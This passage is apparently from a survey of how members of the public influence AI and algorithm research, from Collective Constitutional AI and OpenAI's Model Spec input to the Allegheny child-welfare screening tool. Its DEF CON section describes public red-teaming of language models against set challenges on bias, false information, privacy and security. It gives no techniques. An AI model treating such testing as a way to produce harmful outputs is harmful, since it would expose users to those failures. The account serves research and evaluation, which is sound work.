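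One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is a single anonymous account, but it differs from the case of Mosse's villagers, who asked for what the project could provide. These participants had evidently said something the company did not want to hear, and the company treated their answer as a mistake in the research. A published report of the second round might have shown agreement without mentioning the first.

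The interviews also show a trade-off between clear feedback and open questions. Product teams found it easier to get useful comments, because people can picture a particular product and how it would affect them. But by then the company has already decided to make the product. Research teams, which work further from product deadlines, had more freedom to set their own pace and goals, and reported doing more design work jointly with participants, but their subjects were abstract. One interviewee, who had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, said the exercise lacked focus and the company did not find it useful.

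General-purpose models make this worse, since nobody can list every possible use of a chatbot. The interviewee whose public discussion had lacked focus suggested using specific technologies to start a broader conversation. For example, organisers could show people a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and ask what they would want to know before a government relied on it. This would give participants something concrete to react to while keeping the question open.

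The interviewees did not expect goodwill alone to increase participation. One thought work on making language models truthful should come before more participation. Another observed that five years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected their share prices or revenue. Most wanted regulation to encourage participation, and two suggested learning from the US process for approving medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. The interviewee who had been told to get a different answer warned that companies would look for ways around such rules.

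### Funders and the questions they pay for

Outside companies, the organisations that write calls for research proposals have much of the power to set questions. In May 2023, 53 people met at a workshop in the United States to discuss research with communities that AI systems harm. Roughly half were computing researchers, and half were members of those communities or advocates for them. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports their comments without attributing them to individuals. The organisers had avoided inviting people from industry and government so that everyone could speak freely, though the list of participants includes one Google employee. The report is therefore best read as a set of complaints from people who seek or depend on research money, with no reply from the people who award it.

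The problem interviewees raised most often was that academic incentives can lead researchers to exploit the communities they work with. They also complained that funders define the problem before anyone applies. For example, funders would pay for research on adding more languages to existing social media platforms, but some speakers of those languages would have preferred alternatives to the platforms, or less use of them. A community member who joined one of the funded projects could improve the translations but not ask whether her neighbours would be better off with an alternative.

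Participants also objected that funders pay researchers to discover harms that communities already know about, when the money could be spent on addressing them. Yet elsewhere the report defends research that maps harms in detail, and complains that academics dismiss such work if it offers no solution. Both complaints may be justified, since a harm can be obvious to the people who suffer it and still need documenting before officials will act. The disagreement also suggests that involving affected people would not produce a single agreed agenda.

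The workshop participants had a more specific worry about government money. Public agencies build or buy many of the systems that monitor people, and governments also fund much academic research. The participants said this makes it hard for academics to criticise the systems or reframe the problem. It is easier for a researcher to help design or evaluate an automated welfare programme than to question how it increases surveillance of the people who rely on it. The report doesn't count rejected proposals, so it can't show how often funders turn such questions away. Grant records would also miss any researchers who didn't apply because they expected rejection.

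Sponsors can also use affected people to justify research that those people never asked for. The report cites Chancey Fleet, who has described how others defended face recognition by invoking the needs of blind people without consulting any of them. She argued that disabled people value privacy as much as anyone. Another participant's organisation was listed as a collaborator in a grant proposal, although the researchers had never contacted it. They presumably wanted the credit that funders give for having a community partner. This suggests that requiring participation on an application form will not by itself make researchers consult anyone.

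Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend changes at several points in the funding process:

- Affected people should help to write calls for proposals and sit on the panels that judge them.
- Funders should pay for research on the effects of a technology as well as research on improving it.
- Reviewers should look for evidence that affected people influenced the proposal, and community members should be able to lead or co-lead it.
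- Grants should last long enough for partners to build a relationship, and community partners should receive money directly.

Changing the funding calls would affect the research agenda most, because every later step depends on what a call allows. Evidence that participants influenced the proposal would also help with the counterfactual check, since it would show that they contributed before the grant. The report doesn't describe a funder that has tried all of these measures together, so their likely effects are uncertain. In 2024, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues held four workshops in Montréal with nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five advocates, who made similar demands (*Co-Producing AI*, 2025). They wanted communities to hold decision rights, and one attendee pointed out that monthly meetings are realistic only if the budget covers childcare and travel.

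The US workshop report presents an autism research collaboration, the Academic Autistic Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education, as a model. The partnership has one disabled and one non-disabled co-director, gives participants decision-making power, and provides autistic people with stable jobs. It starts with the questions autistic people want answered. The workshop participant who recommended it had reservations about parts of it, but knew of no other equal partnership in disability advocacy based at a university.

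## Public input and public testing organised with AI developers

Staff at commercial AI companies who were interviewed in 2022 and early 2023 could name few cases of public participation. Several developers have since run or joined large public exercises. The organisers usually published the question they put to people, so it is easier than in most academic projects to see who wrote the opening question, what participants could add, what changed afterwards, and how far up the four levels the change went.

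### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model produces two replies to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Training then rewards replies like those the grader picked. Whoever writes the principles therefore decides what counts as a good reply during training, and at first Anthropic employees wrote them.

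In 2023 the company tried letting the public write them. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit usually called CIP, which had begun holding "Alignment Assemblies" earlier that year to find out how the public could influence AI development. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI and read news about it.
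2. A web page invited them to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and gave 21 sample rules, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
3. Participants voted on at least 30 rules and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
4. CIP removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
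5. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
6. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model.
7. They trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one Anthropic's.

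The score in the fifth step is calculated by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a rule. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57, which is below the cut-off of about 0.72. The larger group had roughly two thirds of the participants, so the rule would fail even though about 83 percent of all participants supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is accurate for small minorities. If a tenth of each group objects to a rule, the score is 0.81 and the rule passes. The process protects a minority only if it is large enough, and votes distinctively enough, for the software to treat it as a group.

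About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on being easy to understand. It also asked the model to be accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. The model trained on the public constitution did as well as the one trained on Anthropic's in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Anthropic's own paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the difference in bias as clear but small.

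The researchers used the same training prompts and kinds of test for both models. Anthropic later said that sharing the prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles might not be relevant to any of them. For example, a rule about disability does little if few of the prompts involve disabled people. The participants changed the standard for grading replies in training, but people would notice only the effects that the developer's existing tests could detect.

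In a policy memo, Anthropic (2023) claimed that public input could reveal blind spots in the design of AI models. The disability principle supports this claim unusually well because Anthropic had published its own constitution before the exercise, so there is a dated record of what it contained. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights and credited this research. The principle passes the survival check, at least for a time. Anthropic has since replaced the earlier list with a new document, *Claude's constitution*, which makes it hard to trace what happened to this principle. Anthropic singled out no other principle in this way, although the web page had told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

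Participants could not change the research question, which was whether a usable chatbot could be trained using public input. Moderators removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI because it was not a rule for the model's behaviour, and the exercise had no place for proposals about who should have access to AI. The statement "AI should not give advice" did reach a vote but won little support. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover public input into a company's organisation or governance, and that it could distract from the need for such input.

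The work left researchers with a new problem, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle, and then tested this. It found that models trained this way followed prohibitions fairly well but struggled with positively worded principles. This is awkward for the public constitution, since more than half of its principles encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. As with VizWiz, material from the public helped to expose a question that researchers then took up.

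### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, within the limits of the law. OpenAI set the topic, research teams chose their methods, and members of the public joined once a team had something to test with them. The company said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

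*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these projects along with other attempts to give people a say in general-purpose models. Participants in the funded projects voted on statements, talked in online chat rooms or joined focus groups. Some teams used language models to run the discussions or summarise the answers. In many cases nobody had said how the resulting statements should be used.

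The programme affected what OpenAI worked on, since in early 2024 the company set up a team to continue research on public input. This apparent change of agenda lasted, but it fails the counterfactual check because OpenAI had chosen public input as its subject before it awarded any grants.

The new team's main published exercise dealt with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said OpenAI wanted much broader input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants didn't read the Spec, but each looked at 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices, scored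 criteria that OpenAI had written, and wrote their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures only agreement with one model's interpretation of a document, much of which can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The company also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced much more or less agreement.

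Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. The researchers noticed some things the model missed, such as how participants would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed risks, such as mass political persuasion, that participants had no reason to consider when ranking single replies. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. The company said one of its main aims was to make its rules more legitimate, but it doubted that such a heavily automated process could do so.

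Seven months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that public feedback had led to many changes since 2024. It listed feedback forms, public criticism and organised public input together, so readers cannot tell which changes came from the survey. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and people outside the company can comment but have no vote on the final version, which is approved by a group drawn from across the company.

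The 2026 account also introduced a set of tests that cover as much of the Spec as possible. Public input could plausibly affect AI evaluation through these tests, because a participant's objection may change a rule, and the new rule may then change a test. OpenAI hasn't published an example that traces a participant's objection to a resulting change in a test. Such an example would be more informative than another survey showing that people broadly approve of the rules.

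### PRISM, where participants chose the conversation

A team led from the University of Oxford gave participants more freedom over the subject. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then held conversations with 21 models. They could talk about anything in some conversations, while in others the researchers asked them to raise something related to their values or something people in their community disagreed about. Participants scored the models' replies without instructions on what made a reply good.

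The researchers linked each person's ratings to an anonymous profile so later users of the data could see who disagreed with whom. They recruited representative samples in Britain and the United States, along with participants from many other countries. All participants had to speak English, which excluded many people affected by language models.

PRISM was built to collect conversations that divide people, whereas a statement that divided the two opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI was unlikely to enter the public constitution. This makes PRISM more useful for finding research questions, because a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as telling the truth, gives researchers little new to investigate about what people want.

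Still, choosing a topic of conversation is different from choosing a topic of research. A participant who asks a model about caring for an elderly parent and dislikes the reply adds a conversation and a score to the dataset. The researchers decide whether to study advice to carers, differences between countries or methods for adapting a model to each user. Others have since used PRISM to build and test personalised models, but there is no sign that participants asked for this work.

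### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. Developers usually hire specialists for it. At the Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023, anyone attending DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, could take part. AI Village, a community of security and AI specialists, ran the event with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, and the White House supported the event.

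The organisers wrote a fixed list of 21 challenges beforehand, drawing on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and covering subjects such as false information, bias, privacy and security. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to pick challenges from the list and submit conversations they thought met the description. According to the organisers, 2,244 people took part and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Participants were not all professional hackers, as SeedAI helped to bring students from community colleges.

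The organisers concluded in their 2024 report that people can receive biased or false answers without trying to attack a system, and that a broad public can add to what specialists find. The first conclusion implies that evaluators should study everyday use as well as deliberate misuse. But researchers had been documenting bias in ordinary use of language models for years, so the event gave them more evidence on an existing question.

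Participants could find failures nobody expected, but only within categories the organisers had already listed. A worker whose employer had replaced her helpline with a chatbot would have found no challenge about whether the employer should have done so. However, a fixed list makes results comparable across thousands of conversations, and participants, with only 50 minutes each, would have struggled to agree on a new one.

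The format lasted longer than any particular finding. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency ran a similar challenge with people from nine Asian countries, which focused on cultural bias and included regional languages. Participants with local knowledge helped describe what bias looked like in their own countries, which gave them some influence over the measures. In company-run tests, the developer usually makes the decisions. Suresh and colleagues observe that the development team decides whether red-teaming findings lead to changes in a model or its documentation.

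### Interviews with users and tests written by communities

In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses the company's chatbot, Claude, to interview people. It follows a plan set by researchers and asks its own follow-up questions. The first study asked 1,250 professionals, including scientists and people in creative work, how they used AI in their jobs. In a second study, published in 2026, about 81,000 Claude users described what they hoped AI would do and what they feared.

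Few research teams could afford to interview so many people any other way. Anthropic still wrote the opening questions, and the second study's participants already used its product. People who avoid chatbots, or who deal with one only because their landlord uses it to answer complaints, had little chance of taking part.

Neither study has been shown to have led to a safety test or research project that Anthropic would not otherwise have pursued. Researchers had already identified many of the worries, so without Anthropic's research plans from before the interviews, it would be hard to tell whether the interviews influenced its research or raised concerns it already planned to study.

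CIP has moved from asking people about rules to helping them write tests. On Weval, a website it launched in 2025, anyone can write prompts and describe what a good answer should contain. The software then runs the prompts on several models and publishes the scores. A group of midwives could use it to check the models' advice about a local medicine without asking a developer to add the subject to its benchmarks.

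*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a project in which researchers from Microsoft and CIP worked with civil-society organisations and community members in India to test how models answer health questions. Community feedback influenced what the tests covered, how the researchers built them and how they scored the answers. The project went further than any of the exercises above because participants helped decide what a good answer should achieve, not just whether they liked it. But the researchers had proposed the general subject, and an automated system did much of the final scoring.

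Samiksha and Weval have changed what some people measure, and their scores are public, but developers do not have to run a test that a community writes or act on the results. The evidence from the survival check would be much stronger if a large developer adopted a community's test and reported the results with each new model.

### How far the changes went

The last column below gives the highest level that the published evidence supports.

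| Exercise | Who wrote the opening question | What participants could add | What changed afterwards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP | Votes and new rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules and later adopted a disability principle | Measures, in training |
| Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI; funded teams chose their methods | Votes, views and discussion | OpenAI set up a team on a subject it had already chosen | Data |
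| Model Spec survey | OpenAI | Rankings, reasons and criteria | OpenAI changed some of its written rules | Measures, if the new rules reach its tests |
| PRISM | University-led researchers | Topics of conversation and scores | Other researchers used the data to study personalised models | Data |
| DEF CON challenge | The event's organisers | Examples of failures on 21 set challenges | Organisers published findings and reused the format | Data |
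| Anthropic's interviews | Anthropic | Hopes, worries and experiences | Anthropic published findings; no link to a new study is established | Data |
| Samiksha | Researchers at Microsoft and CIP | What to test and how to score it | Researchers built a new health benchmark | Measures |

None of the seven exercises reached the research question or the agenda on both checks, which is roughly what we would expect if the sponsor objection is right. Samiksha went furthest in letting people define the test, and it worked through organisations that already existed. But seven exercises are too few to tell whether those organisations or its narrower subject made the difference, and the developers chose which exercises to publicise.

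### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues argue that the limit is partly built into foundation models, the general-purpose models that a developer trains once and many others then build products on. They compared training from human ratings, public rule-writing, red-teaming and work with particular professions or communities, and found that most of these efforts gave people little power over the model. They call this limit the *participatory ceiling* and give two causes for it.

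AI developers have little reason to share control. Training a large model takes data and computing power that few organisations have, and developers answer to their shareholders. Working closely with an advisory board or advocacy group also exposes them to criticism and perhaps to regulation. Even if a developer were willing to share control, outsiders would find it hard to manage without its help. Anthropic said that its public-constitution team probably could not have trained the models without very close help from the people who had invented the method.

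The other cause would remain if a charity or government owned the model. Participation draws on what people know about a particular place or job, but a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who is asked whether it matters more for a chatbot to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She has to guess at situations she may never see, whereas she could say what would go wrong with a tutoring program in her own classroom. And if millions of other people have an equal claim on the same model, her classroom's needs can have very little influence on it.

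This is a good argument about control but a weaker one about influence. The disability principle came from a sample of about a thousand people and made it into a general-purpose model. It suited a model meant for everyone because it had few drawbacks, offended almost nobody and applied in most settings. A local group will find it much harder to win a change that helps its members but inconveniences other users.

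Suresh and colleagues propose adding places to participate between the general model and the people it affects. They continue the building metaphor with three layers:

- The *foundation* is the general-purpose model.
- The *subfloor* is a set of shared data, tests, rules and institutions for one field, such as clinical care. A union, charity, local government or similar body would preferably own it.
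- The *surface* is a particular use, such as one hospital's program for writing up appointments.

Software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes may mishear some accents or repeat false beliefs about which patients feel pain. A single clinic has too little data to check for these errors in every patient group, and the foundation model's developer does not know enough about the clinic. Patient organisations could pool recordings, name the risks they want tested and maintain a shared model for many clinics. Patients and staff at each hospital would then decide whether they wanted the software at all, so they would be accepting or refusing a specific use they can picture.

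Organising at the subfloor level could also change the foundation. In another example, journalists and publishers organise through an existing union, license their work together and demand payment from developers who train on it. A whole industry might have the bargaining power that a single writer almost entirely lacks. This resembles the Norwegian metalworkers' project, where a membership organisation could ask questions that individual workers could not.

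These examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with someone who knew the field. The main risks they name are that none of the three layers would take responsibility for harm, that powerful firms could take control of a subfloor and use it for show, and that people with little spare time would have more meetings to attend. Funding is also difficult. A patients' charity that maintains a speech model has to pay engineers for years, and could easily come to depend on the developer it was supposed to hold to account.

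A university project in Montréal gives some idea of what the middle layer might look like. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on software that generates pictures of public spaces. The organisations' members contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria for judging the pictures. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pictures and used them to retrain an existing image generator. In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgments, of which 700 favoured the retrained model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral.

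Local people had supplied the measures, and the retrained model did better on them among residents who had a preference. The many neutral answers could mean that the pictures looked alike, that something was lost in reducing the 634 concepts to six criteria, or that residents didn't much care which picture a computer drew. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a matter for public discussion and warns against forcing them into a score. The researchers had still chosen to work on image generation, and the comparisons could not show whether residents would have preferred a study of why the benches had disappeared.

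Mushkani and colleagues therefore want participation to start with "co-framing", in which citizens, specialists and engineers agree on the problem and its risks before anyone designs a system. Their proposal includes a community veto. Co-framing would be fairly practical for a city that is about to buy software, but a company that has already trained a general-purpose model has missed the chance to do it, at least until its next model.

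### The developers' case for narrow questions

Developers can reasonably reply that bounded questions produce answers they can use, while open ones may produce nothing useful. In pilots for the public constitution, participants who saw no sample rules were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Without the screening questions, some submitted text that made no sense. OpenAI showed people specific replies because few volunteers would read the whole Spec carefully and because it wanted detailed reasons that it could compare with its rules. The industry interviewee also found that an open discussion of AI lacked focus.

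A narrow question also makes it easier for organisers to keep their promises to participants. Training a chatbot on a constitution can make it more careful about medical claims, but can't give it a way to report crimes, which one participant wanted. Asking people to decide things the organisers can't change would waste their time, and they might reasonably feel cheated.

But the pilots are weak evidence against open questions in general. Their participants came from a survey panel and met an unfamiliar subject on a web page, with little preparation and no discussion. The health partnerships also started with an open invitation, and they got usable questions after months of work on the replies. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend more education and more time for deliberation where people know little about AI. How much work the organisers will do with the answers may matter more than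 how open the question is.

"Out of scope" also covers both statements that made no sense and clear requests for something a constitution could not provide, such as up-to-date information or limits on who may use AI. A developer could keep its narrow question and still pass the clear requests to product, policy or research staff, then publish what they did about each.

Moderators removed about three quarters of the submitted statements, and the summary figures do not show how many of these were questions worth asking. Anthropic published the data from before and after cleaning, which is more than most organisers do, so outsiders can examine what was removed. They could sort the removed statements into duplicates, nonsense and clear requests on other subjects, then check whether Anthropic's later research addressed any of the requests.

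## One child-welfare algorithm evaluated by officials, families and outside statisticians

The exercises run with AI developers differed in both the system discussed and who asked about it, so they cannot show how much the asker matters. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool allows a closer comparison. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used it since August 2016 to score families reported for possible child neglect. The county, affected families and outside statisticians have all examined the tool and asked quite different questions about it.

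### What the score does

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone reports abuse or severe neglect. With less serious reports the county can choose whether to investigate, and the score is there to help its hotline staff decide. The procedure below follows a review of research on such tools by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), with details from the later reanalysis:

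1. A call screener lists everyone in the household and checks their names against the county's data warehouse. It links records from child protection, the jail, and publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, among other services.
2. A statistical model estimates, for each child, the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.
3. Software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each point covers about 5 percent of the children in the records that the developers used for testing, so a 20 places a child in the top 5 percent. Fewer than half of the children with that score are in fact removed.
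4. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the family is "high-risk" and the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is not to.
5. A supervisor can override the default. Investigators never see the score.

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. Allegheny County has since revised it, and the county's Department of Human Services still describes it as in use on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department says there that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm, but the model predicts removal from the home. Much of the dispute about the tool concerns this difference. Harm can go unreported,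 and a judge can remove a child who would not have been harmed at home.

### What the county asked

The county set its question in 2014, when it invited proposals for decision-support tools and predictive analytics, so anyone who joined later was joining a project about prediction. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), officials held three early meetings with key stakeholders and funders, then three open meetings to which they invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The county says in the document that feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example.

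The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who compared the tool with existing practice and found it appropriate, largely because it was more accurate. In the department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), officials agreed that *not* using the most accurate measure would raise ethical problems. They call the reviewers independent, although Dare and several of the tool's developers had co-written the 2012 New Zealand report that the idea for the tool came from.

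*Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), by Hornby Zeller Associates, is a process evaluation, a study of how the launch went. The consultants interviewed 23 staff before the launch and a dozen people afterwards. The outside interviewees came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, and no parents are listed among them. Half of the call screeners surveyed trusted the tool to assess risk accurately.

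Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tested whether the tool worked. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Decisions to investigate became more accurate, and the overall rate of investigations did not rise. For the most part, children whom the county chose not to investigate were re-reported as often as before. The researchers' second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), added longer-term outcomes such as removal.

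These are reasonable questions for an agency that has to answer calls every day. But answering them means judging the tool by the agency's later decisions. If caseworkers and judges sometimes mistake poverty for neglect, a tool that predicts their mistakes will look more accurate.

Officials' other main question was about race. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) compared Black and white families before and after the launch. They used reports that the tool did not affect to check for other trends. According to the county's review, they found that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers had built the tool, yet Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening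 Tool* (2023) describes the study as independent. Still, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found narrower gaps, as did a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues seems to point the other way. It found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent racial disparity in investigations, which workers reduced to 9 percent, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). Both results can be true because Rittenhouse's team compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, while Cheng's compared workers who had the score with the score alone. Cheng's figures need some caution because county employees told the team that they used a different dataset and sent it to the researchers, which led to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

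### What families asked

Virginia Eubanks had attacked the premise of such tools in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarises her argument as a claim that these tools oversample the poor. The county's data warehouse records treatment for families that rely on public services, but not for those that can pay for a private therapist.

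For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with families involved in child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system made people uneasy about adding an algorithm to it. Pandey and Saxena credit this research with documenting the objection to treating poverty as a defect in parents. They don't mention that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built the Allegheny tool, were among its five authors. At least two of the tool's developers therefore had good reason to know what families thought.

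Stapleton and colleagues went further in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). They held seven workshops with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and nonprofit managers, and asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all and what they might do instead. Participants said that the tools widened surveillance and perpetuated racism, and that families should have more say in such decisions. They also suggested alternatives with little or no technology, and some thought giving the money to families would do more good.

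That last suggestion could become a study. The first version of the tool cost about $1.19 million, including about $405,000 for the process and impact evaluations. Neither evaluation compared the tool with giving the money to families. The idea only partly passes the counterfactual check, because other people had already asked whether extra income reduces neglect and the researchers had opened the discussion to alternatives. It did change the question within a university project, where nobody had to defend the tool.

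There is little sign that it survived beyond that. In 2024 the county planned to train screeners better, give them feedback on overrides, change how they see the score, and evaluate effects on outcomes such as child safety. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal agency has since offered $6 million for pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare. The article comes from a group critical of these tools, so its claims warrant caution. It also says that Oregon dropped its own tool weeks after an Associated Press investigation. If so, reporters brought about that refusal, rather than a workshop.

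### What the outside statisticians asked

Besides attending meetings, ACLU staff asked the county for data because they worried that a tool built on records of past discrimination would repeat it and make the results look scientific. The county supplied anonymised records from 2010 to 2014, three months of scores from 2021, and the weight of each factor in several versions of the model. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that employs statisticians, helped with the analysis. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examines which of the developers' technical choices were really policy decisions.

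One such choice was to show screeners the highest score in a household. If three children score 5, 10 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk family even when the caller is worried about the child who scored 5. This rule would have labelled 33 percent of Black households in the data high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size does not explain the difference. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, but it sometimes looked less accurate when the team measured it by household.

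The team then rebuilt the model without some of the most disputed records. They judged the result by the developers' own measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the score from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out mental-health and addiction records also made almost no difference, nor did leaving out records of whether a person had *ever* been in jail or eligible for public benefits. A parent can do nothing to change such a record. In the data, 97 percent of Black households had at least one record of this kind from the benefits system, compared with 80 percent of other households.

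This result is strong because the team accepted the county's standard and still found that the county had a choice. It weakens the argument that accuracy required these records, but not the argument for using a score. The team wrote to the county twice in early 2023 and had received no comment by the time it published.

HRDAG's statisticians and the ACLU's analysts brought a question from outside, but the methods section describes no role for families. They also had a sponsor, as the MacArthur Foundation lists both organisations as grantees. Parents scored by the algorithm may well want that question answered, but according to the published account, professionals chose it.

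### The county's own case

Hotline screeners also made mistakes before 2016, when they had no assessment tool and could not read every relevant record during a call. When the researchers applied the model to past reports, they found that staff had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only 1 percent of which led to a placement within two years. Staff had also declined to investigate reports about one in four of the children the model rated highest-risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that nine in ten of the children rated highest-risk were reported again within two years if nobody investigated, and that half went into foster care if somebody did.

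The county also has an answer to the charge of circularity. The developers compared scores with hospital records, which do not depend on caseworkers. The share of children with a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65 percent among those who scored 20 and 0.03 percent among those who scored 1. The score evidently reflects real danger to some extent, though this doesn't prove that an investigation reduces it.

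On poverty, county officials report that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. The ACLU's team says that a record of eligibility marks parents as riskier forever. The two claims may be about different models, because the county's figure dates from 2019 and the team mostly studied a version in use in 2021, which had different benefits data.

Staff also seem to use their own judgment. When a fault caused the wrong scores to appear during the first year, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones displayed. The county argues that Stapleton's participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair criticism of what they said about racism, but it has no bearing on their view that families could use the money better. No workshop included another affected group, children in danger whom a screener might miss.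 A parent who has been through a needless investigation can speak for other parents but not necessarily for these children.

### Five parts of an evaluation

Matias and Price (2025) argue in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* that evaluators should involve affected people for scientific as well as ethical reasons. Price runs HRDAG, whose *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* lists the five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve. The last two columns of the table apply these parts to Allegheny and to this reference's four levels.

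| Part | What the public can add | In Allegheny | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipoise | People who disagree commit to a shared test and accept its result | No such agreement is on record | None |
| Measurement | A check that the study measures the right thing | Outside analysts measured accuracy by household as well as by child | Measures |
| Explanation | Reasons why the system produces its results | Screeners told researchers that they did not know how the tool weighed its data | Data |
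| Inference | A check for bias in the conclusions drawn from data | Outside analysts rebuilt the model without disputed records | Measures |
| Interpretation | What the findings mean to the people concerned | Families saw poverty where the agency saw risk, and discussed alternatives | Question, in university research only |

Equipoise is the least familiar of the five, and its absence did the most damage here. The county and a parents' group could have agreed in advance that officials would drop the jail and benefits records if the model did nearly as well without them. The ACLU's result would then have settled whether to keep those records. Instead, each side produced its own studies, which the other was free to ignore.

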